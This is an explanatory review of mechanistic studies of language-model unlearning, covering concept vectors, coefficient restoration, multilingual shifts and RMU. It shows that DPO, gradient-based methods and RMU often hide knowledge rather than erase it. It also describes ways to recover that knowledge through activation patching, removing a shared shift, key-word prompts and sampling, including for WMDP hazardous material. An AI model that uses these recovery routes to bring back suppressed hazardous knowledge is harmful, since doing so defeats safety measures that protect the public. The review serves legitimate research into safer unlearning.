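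In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran an early check of this kind on toxic language. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's last-layer activations, then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted insults and swear words. After training with DPO to prefer harmless text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors' coefficients dropped, but the vectors themselves, like every other parameter, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals.

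Small changes in many earlier layers had shifted the residual stream, so it matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely. Much of the shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. In GPT-2 such a neuron has a slightly negative coefficient instead of zero, so a change to its value vector still reaches the stream, with the sign reversed. When Lee and colleagues amplified the keys of just seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

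### How to find a concept vector

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, extended the idea from toxicity to particular concepts such as Harry Potter, Netflix and the Olympic Games. They call a value vector a concept vector if its projection onto the vocabulary clearly shows one concept. Projecting neuron j's value vector v_j gives each token t the score e_t · v_j, where e_t is the token's vector in the output matrix. To find concept vectors, they examine the 200 highest-scoring tokens. For neuron 10,513 in layer 20 of the chat model LLaMA2-7B, these tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

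LLaMA2-7B has 352,256 value vectors, too many to read by hand. As a rough filter, Hong and colleagues dropped 30% of the vectors in each layer based on their average score over the whole vocabulary. They then asked GPT-4 to rate, from 0 to 1, how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic. They read the vectors rated above 0.85 themselves and kept those with a concrete, specific concept. They chose only from middle and upper layers because vectors in early layers mostly stood for something general or grammatical, such as plural verbs.

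A list of related words doesn't prove that the model uses the vector when it answers questions. To test this, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten simple questions about each concept and recorded the model's answers. They then damaged the concept vector by adding random noise to each of its entries,

$$v_j\leftarrow v_j+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.1)$$

with 0.1 as the standard deviation, and left all other weights alone. They asked the same questions again, along with questions about five other concepts, and compared the new answers with the old ones by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that equals 1 for identical texts. A vector passed if the damage lowered the score on its own concept's questions by clearly more than on the others, with a gap of over 0.2. This step eliminated 25 of 130 candidates in LLaMA and 65 of 245 in OLMo-7B, another open model.

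The 285 vectors that passed make up the ConceptVectors benchmark. Each model has 32 layers. The 105 vectors from LLaMA lie in layers 12 to 27, and the 180 from OLMo lie in layers 8 to 28. Each concept also comes with its questions and about nine or ten half-paragraphs from Wikipedia for the model to complete.

### What unlearning does to these vectors

Hong and colleagues used a range of methods to make the models unlearn the concepts, and compared each concept vector before and after by cosine similarity. They also compared the lists of top tokens, T before and T̂ after, by their Jaccard similarity, called top-token overlap here:

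$$J=\frac{|T\cap\hat T|}{|T\cup\hat T|}$$

If two new tokens replace two of the 200, the lists share 198 of 202 distinct tokens, so J is 0.98.

The table gives their averages, with LLaMA before the slash and OLMo after. The last two columns are BLEU scores against the original model's answers, so a successful method should score low on the target concept and high on unrelated ones.

| Method | Top-token overlap | Cosine similarity | Target answers | Unrelated answers |
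|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 / 0.970 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.119 / 0.056 | 0.169 / 0.057 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 / 0.969 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.131 / 0.148 | 0.235 / 0.059 |
| DPO | 0.983 / 0.971 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.179 / 0.159 | 0.263 / 0.066 |
| NPO | 0.985 / 0.959 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.186 / 0.065 | 0.262 / 0.159 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 0.980 / 0.970 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.195 / 0.191 | 0.298 / 0.173 |
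| Same, value vectors only | 0.983 / 0.968 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.245 / 0.205 | 0.303 / 0.279 |
| RMU, standard | 0.999 / 0.998 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.157 / 0.135 | 0.204 / 0.271 |
| RMU, enhanced | 0.722 / 0.750 | 0.921 / 0.917 | 0.129 / 0.127 | 0.253 / 0.239 |
| MEMIT, empty response | 0.725 / 0.778 | 0.924 / 0.941 | 0.087 / 0.121 | 0.379 / 0.316 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.813 / 0.592 | 0.964 / 0.903 | 0.036 / 0.053 | 0.349 / 0.319 |
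| Needle | 0.058 / 0.024 | 0.194 / 0.045 | 0.532 / 0.331 | 0.947 / 0.786 |

The gradient and preference methods left the concept vectors almost unchanged. Cosine similarity stayed at 0.999, and at most about four of the 200 top tokens changed. This was true even when Hong and colleagues used NPO to train only the matrices that contain the value vectors.

The same methods drastically changed the models' answers about both the target concept and unrelated topics. After gradient difference, OLMo's answers to unrelated questions had a BLEU score of 0.059, lower than the score for its answers about the concept it was supposed to forget. BLEU exaggerates the damage somewhat because it penalises any rewording, but these models had clearly changed in ways that don't appear in the concept vectors.

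MEMIT is a model-editing method that rewrites chosen facts by changing MLP weights in a few layers. Hong and colleagues gave it an average of 47 facts per concept and tested two versions. One replaces the object of each fact, such as "J.K. Rowling" in "the author of Harry Potter is J.K. Rowling", with a meaningless placeholder, and the other spreads the model's next-word probabilities as evenly as possible. MEMIT changed the concept vectors far more than fine-tuning did, lowered the target scores further, and preserved more of the unrelated answers.

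But for each concept, the researchers had set MEMIT to edit the layer that contained the concept vector and the three layers before it. They similarly set the enhanced version of RMU to edit that layer and the two before it. The standard version of RMU edits fixed layers, usually 5 to 7, and every concept vector is in a later layer. Its near-perfect overlap scores therefore follow from the choice of layers and are weak evidence of whether RMU removes knowledge.

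### What happens when one vector is destroyed

Needle is an unlearning method that applies the noise from the validation step. Hong and colleagues call it an oracle because using it requires knowing in advance which vector to damage. It left only about 22 of the top 200 tokens in place on LLaMA and about nine on OLMo. Answers about the concept still had a BLEU score of 0.532 on LLaMA and 0.331 on OLMo.

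If the concept vector had held everything the model knew about the concept, the answers should have changed much more. Hong and colleagues reasonably infer that other parameters hold the rest. MEMIT, which edits about 44,000 vectors while Needle damages one, brought LLaMA's target score below 0.09. Some of the benchmark's entries also suggest that knowledge of a concept is distributed. LLaMA has a vector for opioids in layer 17 and one for heroin in layer 18, and both promote "drug", "op" and "morph". Damaging either would probably leave much of what the model knows about heroin intact.

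A wrong answer can score well if it repeats the wording of the question, so 0.532 does not mean that 53% of the knowledge survived. When asked which smart speaker houses Amazon's Alexa assistant, the damaged LLaMA restated the question almost word for word and then produced nonsense where "Echo" should have been. Most of that sentence matches the original answer, although the fact is missing.

The noise may also have disrupted answers that the model still had the knowledge to give. On LLaMA, Needle moved the concept vector by an average L2 distance of 6.5 and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.194 to the original. If the noise pointed in a random direction, these figures imply that the original vector had a length of about 1.3 and the noise was roughly five times as long. The damaged model adds this large random vector to the residual stream every time the neuron fires. Some of its answers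 about Harry Potter consist mostly of the letter R, which seems more likely to result from this interference than from missing knowledge.

As a control, Hong and colleagues damaged a randomly chosen concept vector, which left the target score close to 1. But a neuron that hardly fires on a question adds hardly any noise to the answer, so the control can't distinguish interference from lost content. Setting the vector to zero would be a cleaner test. Hong and colleagues also describe Needle as noise alone in the main text, but state in an appendix that the main experiments combined it with gradient ascent. The noise experiments establish that these neurons are much more active when the model answers questions about their concepts than otherwise, but not how much of the knowledge each vector contains.

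### Lower coefficients explain only part of the change

If the value vectors stay the same, unlearning may have reduced their coefficients, as DPO did for toxicity. Hong and colleagues measured these coefficients in LLaMA for ten concepts whose vectors overlapped little, using ten questions per concept. The mean coefficient of the concept vectors was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Adversarial prompts generally raised it again in the unlearned models, but they also raised it in the original model.

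Gradient difference reduced the coefficient by only 14%, from 2.50 to 2.14, which seems too small to explain the almost complete change in the answers. DPO reduced it by 43% but changed LLaMA's target answers less. Something else in the network must have changed too, such as other neurons, the attention blocks or the last steps before the output.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much the recognisable neurons contribute to the reduction. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with those from another to see what they cause. In four models as they were before DPO, they set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.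 Lee and colleagues' finding that the vectors survive held in all four models, with cosine similarities of 0.99, but their account of how DPO works was less well supported, especially outside GPT-2.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that pushed less, toxicity fell further than under DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Llama and Gemma, the drop was 85% and 94% as large as under DPO. Many of these neurons have no obvious connection with toxic words, so a search for recognisable vectors would have missed them. If unlearning a fact works the same way, concept vectors show only a small part of what changed.

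### Does an intact vector mean intact knowledge?

Hong and colleagues argue that a method must change the concept vectors to remove a concept, though changing them may not be enough. Their best evidence is that damaging the vectors made forgetting more robust. On the ten selected concepts in LLaMA, Needle could keep target scores below 0.05 even under adversarial prompts, while scores for unrelated answers stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. No other method kept unrelated answers that good without letting much more of the target come back. The interference from the noise weakens this evidence, because a model that outputs strings of R's won't reveal the concept under any prompt.

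The condition is most plausible for concepts learned in pretraining. A model trained without any text about Harry Potter would be very unlikely to have a vector that promotes "Harry", "Hog" and "wand" together. The condition is much less plausible for facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning. In the TOFU experiments described above, the retrained reference was only about 3 units away from the original model, across a billion weights. If the change is spread fairly evenly, each weight differs by about 0.0001, and a value vector with entries of around 0.02 would keep a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. Cosine similarity would therefore show almost no forgetting even in the retrained model, which is the ideal result of unlearning.

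A concept vector's projection shows that certain words belong together, but not how they are related. For example, a vector that promotes "Harry" and "Row" doesn't show whether Rowling wrote the books or appears in them. Some of that information may be in attention, which the benchmark leaves out. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning could have erased parts of a concept there, or in MLP weights they did not examine, without affecting the vectors they tracked.

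The benchmark also contains only concepts whose vectors are easy to find. Hong and colleagues examined more than 700,000 value vectors across the two models and kept 285. They argue that any effective unlearning method should be able to handle these cases, which makes them a fair test. But the sample can't be used to estimate how often models store knowledge in this form, and rarely mentioned facts, including many private ones, may have no vector of their own.

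### When concepts share a neuron

Editing a concept vector is safe only if the neuron has no other important function. Many researchers have doubted that neurons meet this condition because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting unrelated concepts share them. Several studies from 2026 question how far this applies to MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that individual neurons form as sparse a set of features as those that sparse autoencoders learn. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

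*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some served several unrelated purposes. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, compared with random text.

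These results make it more credible that a concept vector means what its top tokens suggest, but they don't guarantee that it belongs to only one concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John. Damaging this neuron to remove hacking knowledge could also damage an answer about the Bible. The neuron adds "John" through a negative coefficient, which reverses its value vector. A search like that of Hong and colleagues would therefore miss it, because it looks only at the highest-scoring tokens.

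Such overlaps involve related words more often than unrelated ideas. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something connected with the fact. This picture fits the Needle results better than a single neuron for each concept or an unreadable mixture does.

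The number of neurons involved may grow as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. This doesn't measure how many neurons store a given fact, but it is a reason not to assume results from 7-billion-parameter models carry over to much larger ones.

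Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared every neuron before and after unlearning, without choosing a few recognisable vectors in advance. They studied published models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

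## How recall changes while stored knowledge stays

A value vector adds to an answer only when its neuron fires, so a model could keep everything it has stored about Harry Potter and still fail to use it. The first direct test of this idea was the restoration experiment mentioned at the end of the first section, which Hong and colleagues ran for *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

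### Restoring one part at a time

Hong and colleagues used DPO or gradient difference to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Star Wars, eBay and diabetes. For each concept, they trained on 6,000 passages from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data, or from RedPajama, a public replica of LLaMA's pretraining data.

They then asked ten questions about the concept and restored one type of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers together. They patched in the original model's activations for the MLP coefficients and attention outputs, and copied back the original weights for the value vectors.

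Their measure, the knowledge recovery score (KRS), compares logits, the scores a model gives to all tokens before the softmax. Let L be the logits of the original model, L* those of the unlearned model, and L° those of the unlearned model after a restoration. MSE is the mean squared error, averaged over the questions and over the next 30 tokens of each answer:

$$\mathrm{KRS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(L^{\circ},L)}{\mathrm{MSE}(L^{*},L)}$$

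A score of 0 means that the restoration brought the logits no closer to the original, and 1 means that they match it exactly.

Suppose "Ron" and "a" are the only possible next words after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". One neuron's value vector adds 2 points to "Ron" per unit of its coefficient and nothing to "a". The rest of the network gives "Ron" 1 point and "a" 4. In the original model the coefficient is 3, so "Ron" scores 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 and has a probability of 95%. Unlearning lowers the coefficient to 0.2. "Ron" now scores 1.4, and its probability drops to 7%, although the value vector has not changed.

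Copying back the value vector has no effect here (KRS 0), while setting the coefficient back to 3 fully repairs the output (KRS 1). If restoring attention in an earlier layer raises the coefficient only to 1, "Ron" scores 3 and the error falls from 5.6 points to 4. The KRS is then 1 − 16/31.36 = 0.49, but "a" is still the most likely output, at 73%, so a KRS of about 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers have been recovered.

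Hong and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the restored component could affect what later layers computed. In the second, the researchers held the other two components at their unlearned values in the restored layers and all later ones.

| Restored component | KRS when later layers can react | KRS with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 | very small |
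| Attention outputs | above 0.3 from layer 15, above 0.4 from layer 27 | at most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients of the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Attention has little effect by itself. Most of its effect in the first version came through later MLP layers, whose coefficients moved back towards their original values once they received the original attention outputs. KRS uses squared errors, which makes the gap between the components look larger than it is. A score of 0.8 means the typical logit error is still 45% as large as before (the square root of 0.2), and a score of 0.3 means it is still 84% as large.

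The coefficients that matter most are in later layers than any of the concept vectors described above. Hong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes these late coefficients because this alters the output faster than rewriting stored knowledge would.

### What a restored activation brings with it

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the MLPs and changes how the model retrieves it. The high score for late coefficients supports only part of this conclusion.

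A neuron's coefficient, f(x·k), depends on everything that earlier layers have added to its input x. In the original model's last layers, x may already contain the answer, in which case the coefficients reflect it. LLaMA's last three layers have about 33,000 coefficients at each token position. Copying them into the unlearned model gives it the result of the original model's recall.

A model that never learned who Harry's friends are may well have a neuron that promotes "Ron", since it is a common name, but on the prompt in the example above the neuron's coefficient would stay low, say at 0.2. If someone sets the coefficient to 3, this model answers "Ron" too, but the person who set it has supplied the missing fact.

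In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all 200 TOFU authors and another on only 190 of them. The second copy never saw the other ten authors, so it served as the retrained reference for them. Given a question about one of those ten and the preceding part of the answer, the reference predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, presumably because many words in an answer follow from grammar or from the question. Its accuracy rose to 100% when they replaced its residual-stream vector at the last position with the vector from the copy trained on all 200.

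Kim and colleagues infer that a model selects a token at some intermediate layer, which varies widely between inputs, and that the remaining layers only read it out. A model that never learned a fact can also do this readout, so even perfect unlearning should leave it intact. A successful patch therefore does not show that the model receiving it has stored the answer.

The control differs from the earlier experiment because Kim and colleagues replaced the whole stream vector, while Hong and colleagues replaced only the coefficients. The earlier experiment would also be hard to repeat on a retrained reference, because the concepts it used came from pretraining. But the same doubt applies to any activation copied from late in the original model's run.

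Restoring value vectors avoids this problem because weights don't contain an answer computed for the current question. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains more generally that patching activations locates where information takes effect during a run, while patching weights gives evidence about the parameters themselves.

Even so, a low score for value vectors is weak evidence that they are intact. Suppose unlearning had erased the vector for "Ron" and also lowered its coefficient to 0.2. Restoring the vector would then raise the score of "Ron" only from 1 to 1.4, for a KRS of 0.13, because the neuron would barely fire. Hong and colleagues also never restored more than five layers at once, so they could have missed small changes that add up across all 32.

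The coefficient experiment provides better evidence. It multiplied the unlearned model's own value vectors by the restored coefficients, and the output came close to the original model's, so the value vectors in the last layers must still work. The experiment doesn't test whether the unlearned model can still get from "Harry Potter's two best friends" to "Ron". Lee and colleagues examine that in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* by patching in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original.

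### Where the activations start to differ

Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after unlearning without transplanting anything. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the facts, and used DPO with "I don't know" answers to make the model forget two authors. It then measured the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at the last token of each question. The similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and then fell sharply, although for Chinese it dropped slightly more in the earlier layers than for the other languages.

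The fall in the late layers was almost inevitable, because the activation at the last token determines the first word of the answer. If one model starts to name an author and the other starts to say "I'm not sure", their final-layer activations must differ, whether or not the stored knowledge has changed.

The similarity in earlier layers is more informative, but it has limits too. Activations in transformers tend to point in similar directions anyway, and even unrelated questions have a high cosine similarity. The researchers caution that similarity does not directly measure whether the model retrieves a fact. They also averaged the activations over all forget questions and found that this average had moved by a roughly constant distance at every depth, for most languages. They therefore split the change for question i at a given layer into two parts:

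$$\Delta_i=g+\varepsilon_i$$

The shift g is common to all forget questions and has about the same size in early and late layers. The part ε_i is specific to each question and grows towards the output. So the early layers also changed, but mostly in the same way for every forget question.

The researchers used this common shift to restore forgotten answers without supplying them. They estimated the shift by making a second model unlearn different authors, then removed it from the first model's activations. Qwen regained more than half of its lost score on English questions about the forgotten authors, and Gemma2-9B regained about 90%. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. Because the shift was estimated from questions about other people, the forgotten facts must have come from the unlearned model. This is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than a high KRS, though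 it covers only a few facts that fine-tuning had recently added. The researchers also tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget questions, so the recovery figures are upper limits.

Separate results from before unlearning show that a model can retrieve a fact and still fail to express it. After learning the facts in English, Qwen scored 11 out of 100 on the same questions in German. When the researchers told it to answer the German questions in English, the score rose by 61 points. The German questions evidently led the model to the right information, but it failed to put the answers into German.

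However, unlearning in one language can lower recall in another. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. After unlearning in English, its Turkish score fell by 55 points. A shift shared across languages could explain this drop better than damage to English output.

### Which words in the question still count

Another way to study recall is to ask which words of a question drive the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, deleted one token of the question at a time and measured how much less probable the answer became. For token x_i of question x and answer y, its contribution is

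$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},\,y)$$

where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If LP is −0.2 for the full question and −1.5 without the word "Scotland", that word contributes 1.3.

They applied this to three language models and six unlearning methods. One question was about the pay rise that nurses and other health workers in Scotland had accepted from April 2023. The original model answered 6.5%, influenced mainly by words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, these words no longer influenced the answer, and the model answered 7%.

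Zhang and colleagues checked whether the most influential words before and after unlearning overlapped enough to count as the same focus. On questions about BBC news articles, the focus stayed the same in 69.6% of cases where the model still answered correctly and in 35.4% of cases where it no longer did. The figures were 49.6% and 28.2% for the Harry Potter books, and 24.3% and 18.0% for the biology part of WMDP.

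Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words, but the change in focus could instead result from the change in answer. After unlearning, they measured how much each word contributed to whatever answer the model then gave, and a wrong answer will often depend on different words from the right one. A model retrained without the data might show the same change, but they did not test one. On WMDP, the model had also lost its original focus in three-quarters of the questions it still answered correctly, so focus probably doesn't determine whether it remembers. They attribute the small difference on WMDP to the multiple-choice format, which makes the model less dependent on key words.

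They also tested the idea by adding words to the prompt that drew attention to the original key words. This recovered 51.2% of the forgotten news answers and 30.7% of those about Harry Potter, while sampling repeatedly from the same models recovered 33.8% and 15.3%. The added words came from the question, so they did not reveal the answer. But the researchers tried several combinations of words per question, so some successes may be luck. Luck is a particular problem for WMDP, where they report 54.4%, because repeated guesses among four options often include the right one.

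### A feature below the threshold

Language models are too complicated for anyone to trace every contribution to an answer. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) therefore studies suppression in a very small network, an autoencoder that compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs them. Each number gives the strength of one feature and is zero nine times out of ten. Every output passes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After training the network, the researchers penalised it for outputting one feature, B, while keeping the encoder, which does the compressing, fixed.

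Training could stop B from affecting the network's output by lowering the bias, a constant added before the ReLU. Suppose that B contributes 0.5 to the sum entering the ReLU and the bias is −0.7. The sum is −0.2, so the network outputs zero. Raising the bias to −0.1 makes the output 0.4 for the same input, while an input without B still gives zero. This works because the information about B was still present before the ReLU when the output was zero.

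Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, with ties counted as half. In 100 networks where B shared its direction with another feature, AUROC after suppression was 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Restoring the old bias of that single output raised it to 0.815. Even then, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the networks detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

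A larger output does not by itself prove recovery. In another intervention, the researchers replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. The output for B grew, but AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was now larger for inputs without B than for inputs with it.

Samanta and colleagues state that the result has narrow limits. A fixed encoder preserves the feature by construction, but when they let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest, B's contribution to the compressed state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501). A more flexible classifier could still detect B (AUROC 0.722), but a little added noise reduced this to chance. With an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias brought AUROC to only 0.538. With GELU, a smooth activation function, suppression made the output about twenty times smaller but left AUROC at 0.851, so the feature had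 never disappeared from the output.

When the encoder could change, training only the other 15 outputs also nearly eliminated B, because B interfered with their reconstruction and contributed nothing useful. A network can therefore lose a feature even when training does not penalize that feature. Unlearning in language models often trains early layers too, and most current models use smooth activation functions, so the simple threshold mechanism may not carry over. The experiment shows that an output can be silent while the internal signal remains usable, depending on which parameters training can change.

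### Why unrelated answers change too

If unlearning mostly changes coefficients in the last layers, it should affect more than the target concept, because every answer passes through those layers. Hong and colleagues tested this with DPO, NPO, NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and gradient difference. After each pass over the training data, they compared the model's answers with its original ones, on both the target concept and 50 unrelated questions. Answers to the unrelated questions drifted from the originals as answers about the target did.

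The gradient formula from the section on weight changes suggests why. To lower a coefficient, training moves the neuron's key in the direction opposite to its input x. Suppose a forget question has input (2, 1) and an unrelated question has input (2, −1). If the function f is close to linear, reducing the coefficient by 2.8 on the first question, as in the example with "Ron", also reduces it by 1.68 on the second, or 60% as much. The more the two inputs have in common, the more the coefficient changes on the second question. A retain term can counteract this only for inputs that resemble the retain data.

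Hong and colleagues did not isolate the late layers as the cause of the damage, and their measure, BLEU, somewhat overstates it. Kim and colleagues come closer to a causal test. For each forget example, they applied existing losses at the layer where the original model's answer stabilizes, so that example's forget loss could not change later layers. On TOFU, the model's score on the material it should keep rose from 0.797 to 0.944 for gradient difference and from 0.859 to 0.945 for NPO, compared with 0.943 for the retrained reference. Forgetting did not get worse, although gradient difference still failed the test against the reference. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that changes to the readout layers cause much of the collateral damage.

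Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to the training text. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" identify the fact, but the loss applies equally to ordinary words such as "when" and "get". They found that in models that had collapsed into nonsense, no word of the prompt influenced the output. Both explanations may be right, since the model processes common words through the same late layers as the names it is supposed to forget.

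## How representation misdirection disrupts activations

Losses on a model's output change recall mainly near the end of the network. RMU disrupts it much earlier. Li and colleagues designed the method to scramble the activations of one chosen layer, ℓ, whenever the model reads text from the forget set. Let h_θ(t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, h_0(t) the same vector in the original model, and n the number of tokens in a text. The forget loss is

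$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here u is a vector of length 1, and the constant c sets the length of the target. Li and colleagues draw each entry of u at random between 0 and 1, rescale the result, and keep it fixed throughout training. Every token of every forget text therefore has the same target. A retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones:

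$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α is a constant between 350 and 1,600 depending on the model.

An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the forgetting came from the greater length (norm) of the activations, so they switched to a random direction and got the same results. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction u with a vector associated with truthfulness, and RMU still unlearned hazardous knowledge while the model's score on a truthfulness test rose.

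Li and colleagues' code trains only the value vectors of layer ℓ and the two layers before it, where ℓ is 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and 15 for Yi-34B. The keys don't change, so the same neurons respond to the same inputs, at least in the first of the three layers.

This is enough to add a large vector on hazardous text and almost nothing elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 neurons fire on hazardous text with a coefficient of 0.5 and stay inactive on other text. If training adds 0.013·u to each of their value vectors, the MLP's output on hazardous text grows by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.013 = 6.5 in the direction of u, which is the value of c that Li and colleagues used for Zephyr. The weights move by an L2 distance of only about 0.4. Many small edits in the same direction add up, which helps explain how RMU can have such a strong effect while changing the weights so little.

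In Li and colleagues' own tests on Zephyr, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by only one point. But few neurons fire only on hazardous text, and accuracy also dropped sharply on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares words from the forget set to backdoor triggers, because a harmless question that contains one can also set off the disruption and get a wrong or nonsensical answer.

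### A hazardous question on its way through the model

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr with its RMU version on a handful of hazardous prompts. Their note is informal and reports a few days' work on a single model. At the last token of each prompt, the two models' activations were similar until the output of layer 7, where they suddenly diverged and the norm of the RMU model's activations jumped. When asked how a certain processor mode affects developing exploits, the original model explained it fluently, but the RMU model produced a few disconnected words, then "The" and blank lines.

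Li and colleagues saw the same rise in norm on Yi-34B, beginning after about 200 training steps and only on hazardous text. On harmless texts about biology and computing, the norms stayed close to their original values, even though the retain loss had used only Wikipedia articles.

A large extra vector disrupts the later layers because of normalisation. As *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains, a transformer rescales the residual stream each time an attention block or MLP reads it, and once more before the unembedding. Leaving aside constants and learned weights, it divides the stream by its own length:

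$$N(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Suppose the original signal s has length 1, and RMU adds a vector r that is ten times as long and at right angles to it. The sum has length √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05. After normalisation, the part from s has length 1/10.05, or about 0.10, and the part from r has length 0.995. The next block therefore receives the original signal at about a tenth of its former strength.

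A neuron whose key gives s a score of 3 normally fires strongly, but it now gets only 0.3 from s. If its key points slightly away from r, it might get −0.5 from r, for a total of −0.2, and barely respond. Another neuron whose key points slightly towards r might get +0.5 from r on every hazardous question, regardless of topic.

Activations for different questions also become more similar. Two signals at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding the same r to both raises it to 100/101, or about 0.99. The tokens within a question become similar in the same way, so attention can barely distinguish which ones to draw information from. The later layers work as before, but they receive nearly the same input at every position, so the text they produce has little to do with the question.

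The added vector may matter less in later layers, since the norm of the residual stream normally grows exponentially with depth, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). But the layers in between have already computed their contributions from distorted inputs.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analysed the effect on the output. They assumed that every forget token leaves layer ℓ as

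$$h_\theta(t)=c\,u+\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small random error. If the rest of the network is roughly linear around c·u, the average logits are the same for every hazardous prompt, and only ε makes them vary. Dang and colleagues expected such a model to be unsure of its next word. To test this, they had Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each WMDP question in biology and cybersecurity and recorded the highest logit at each step. These values were lower after RMU and more tightly clustered. That fits the prediction, but it doesn't establish that ε is mere noise. If it were, nothing about the question would survive past layer ℓ.

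### What happens when the added direction is removed

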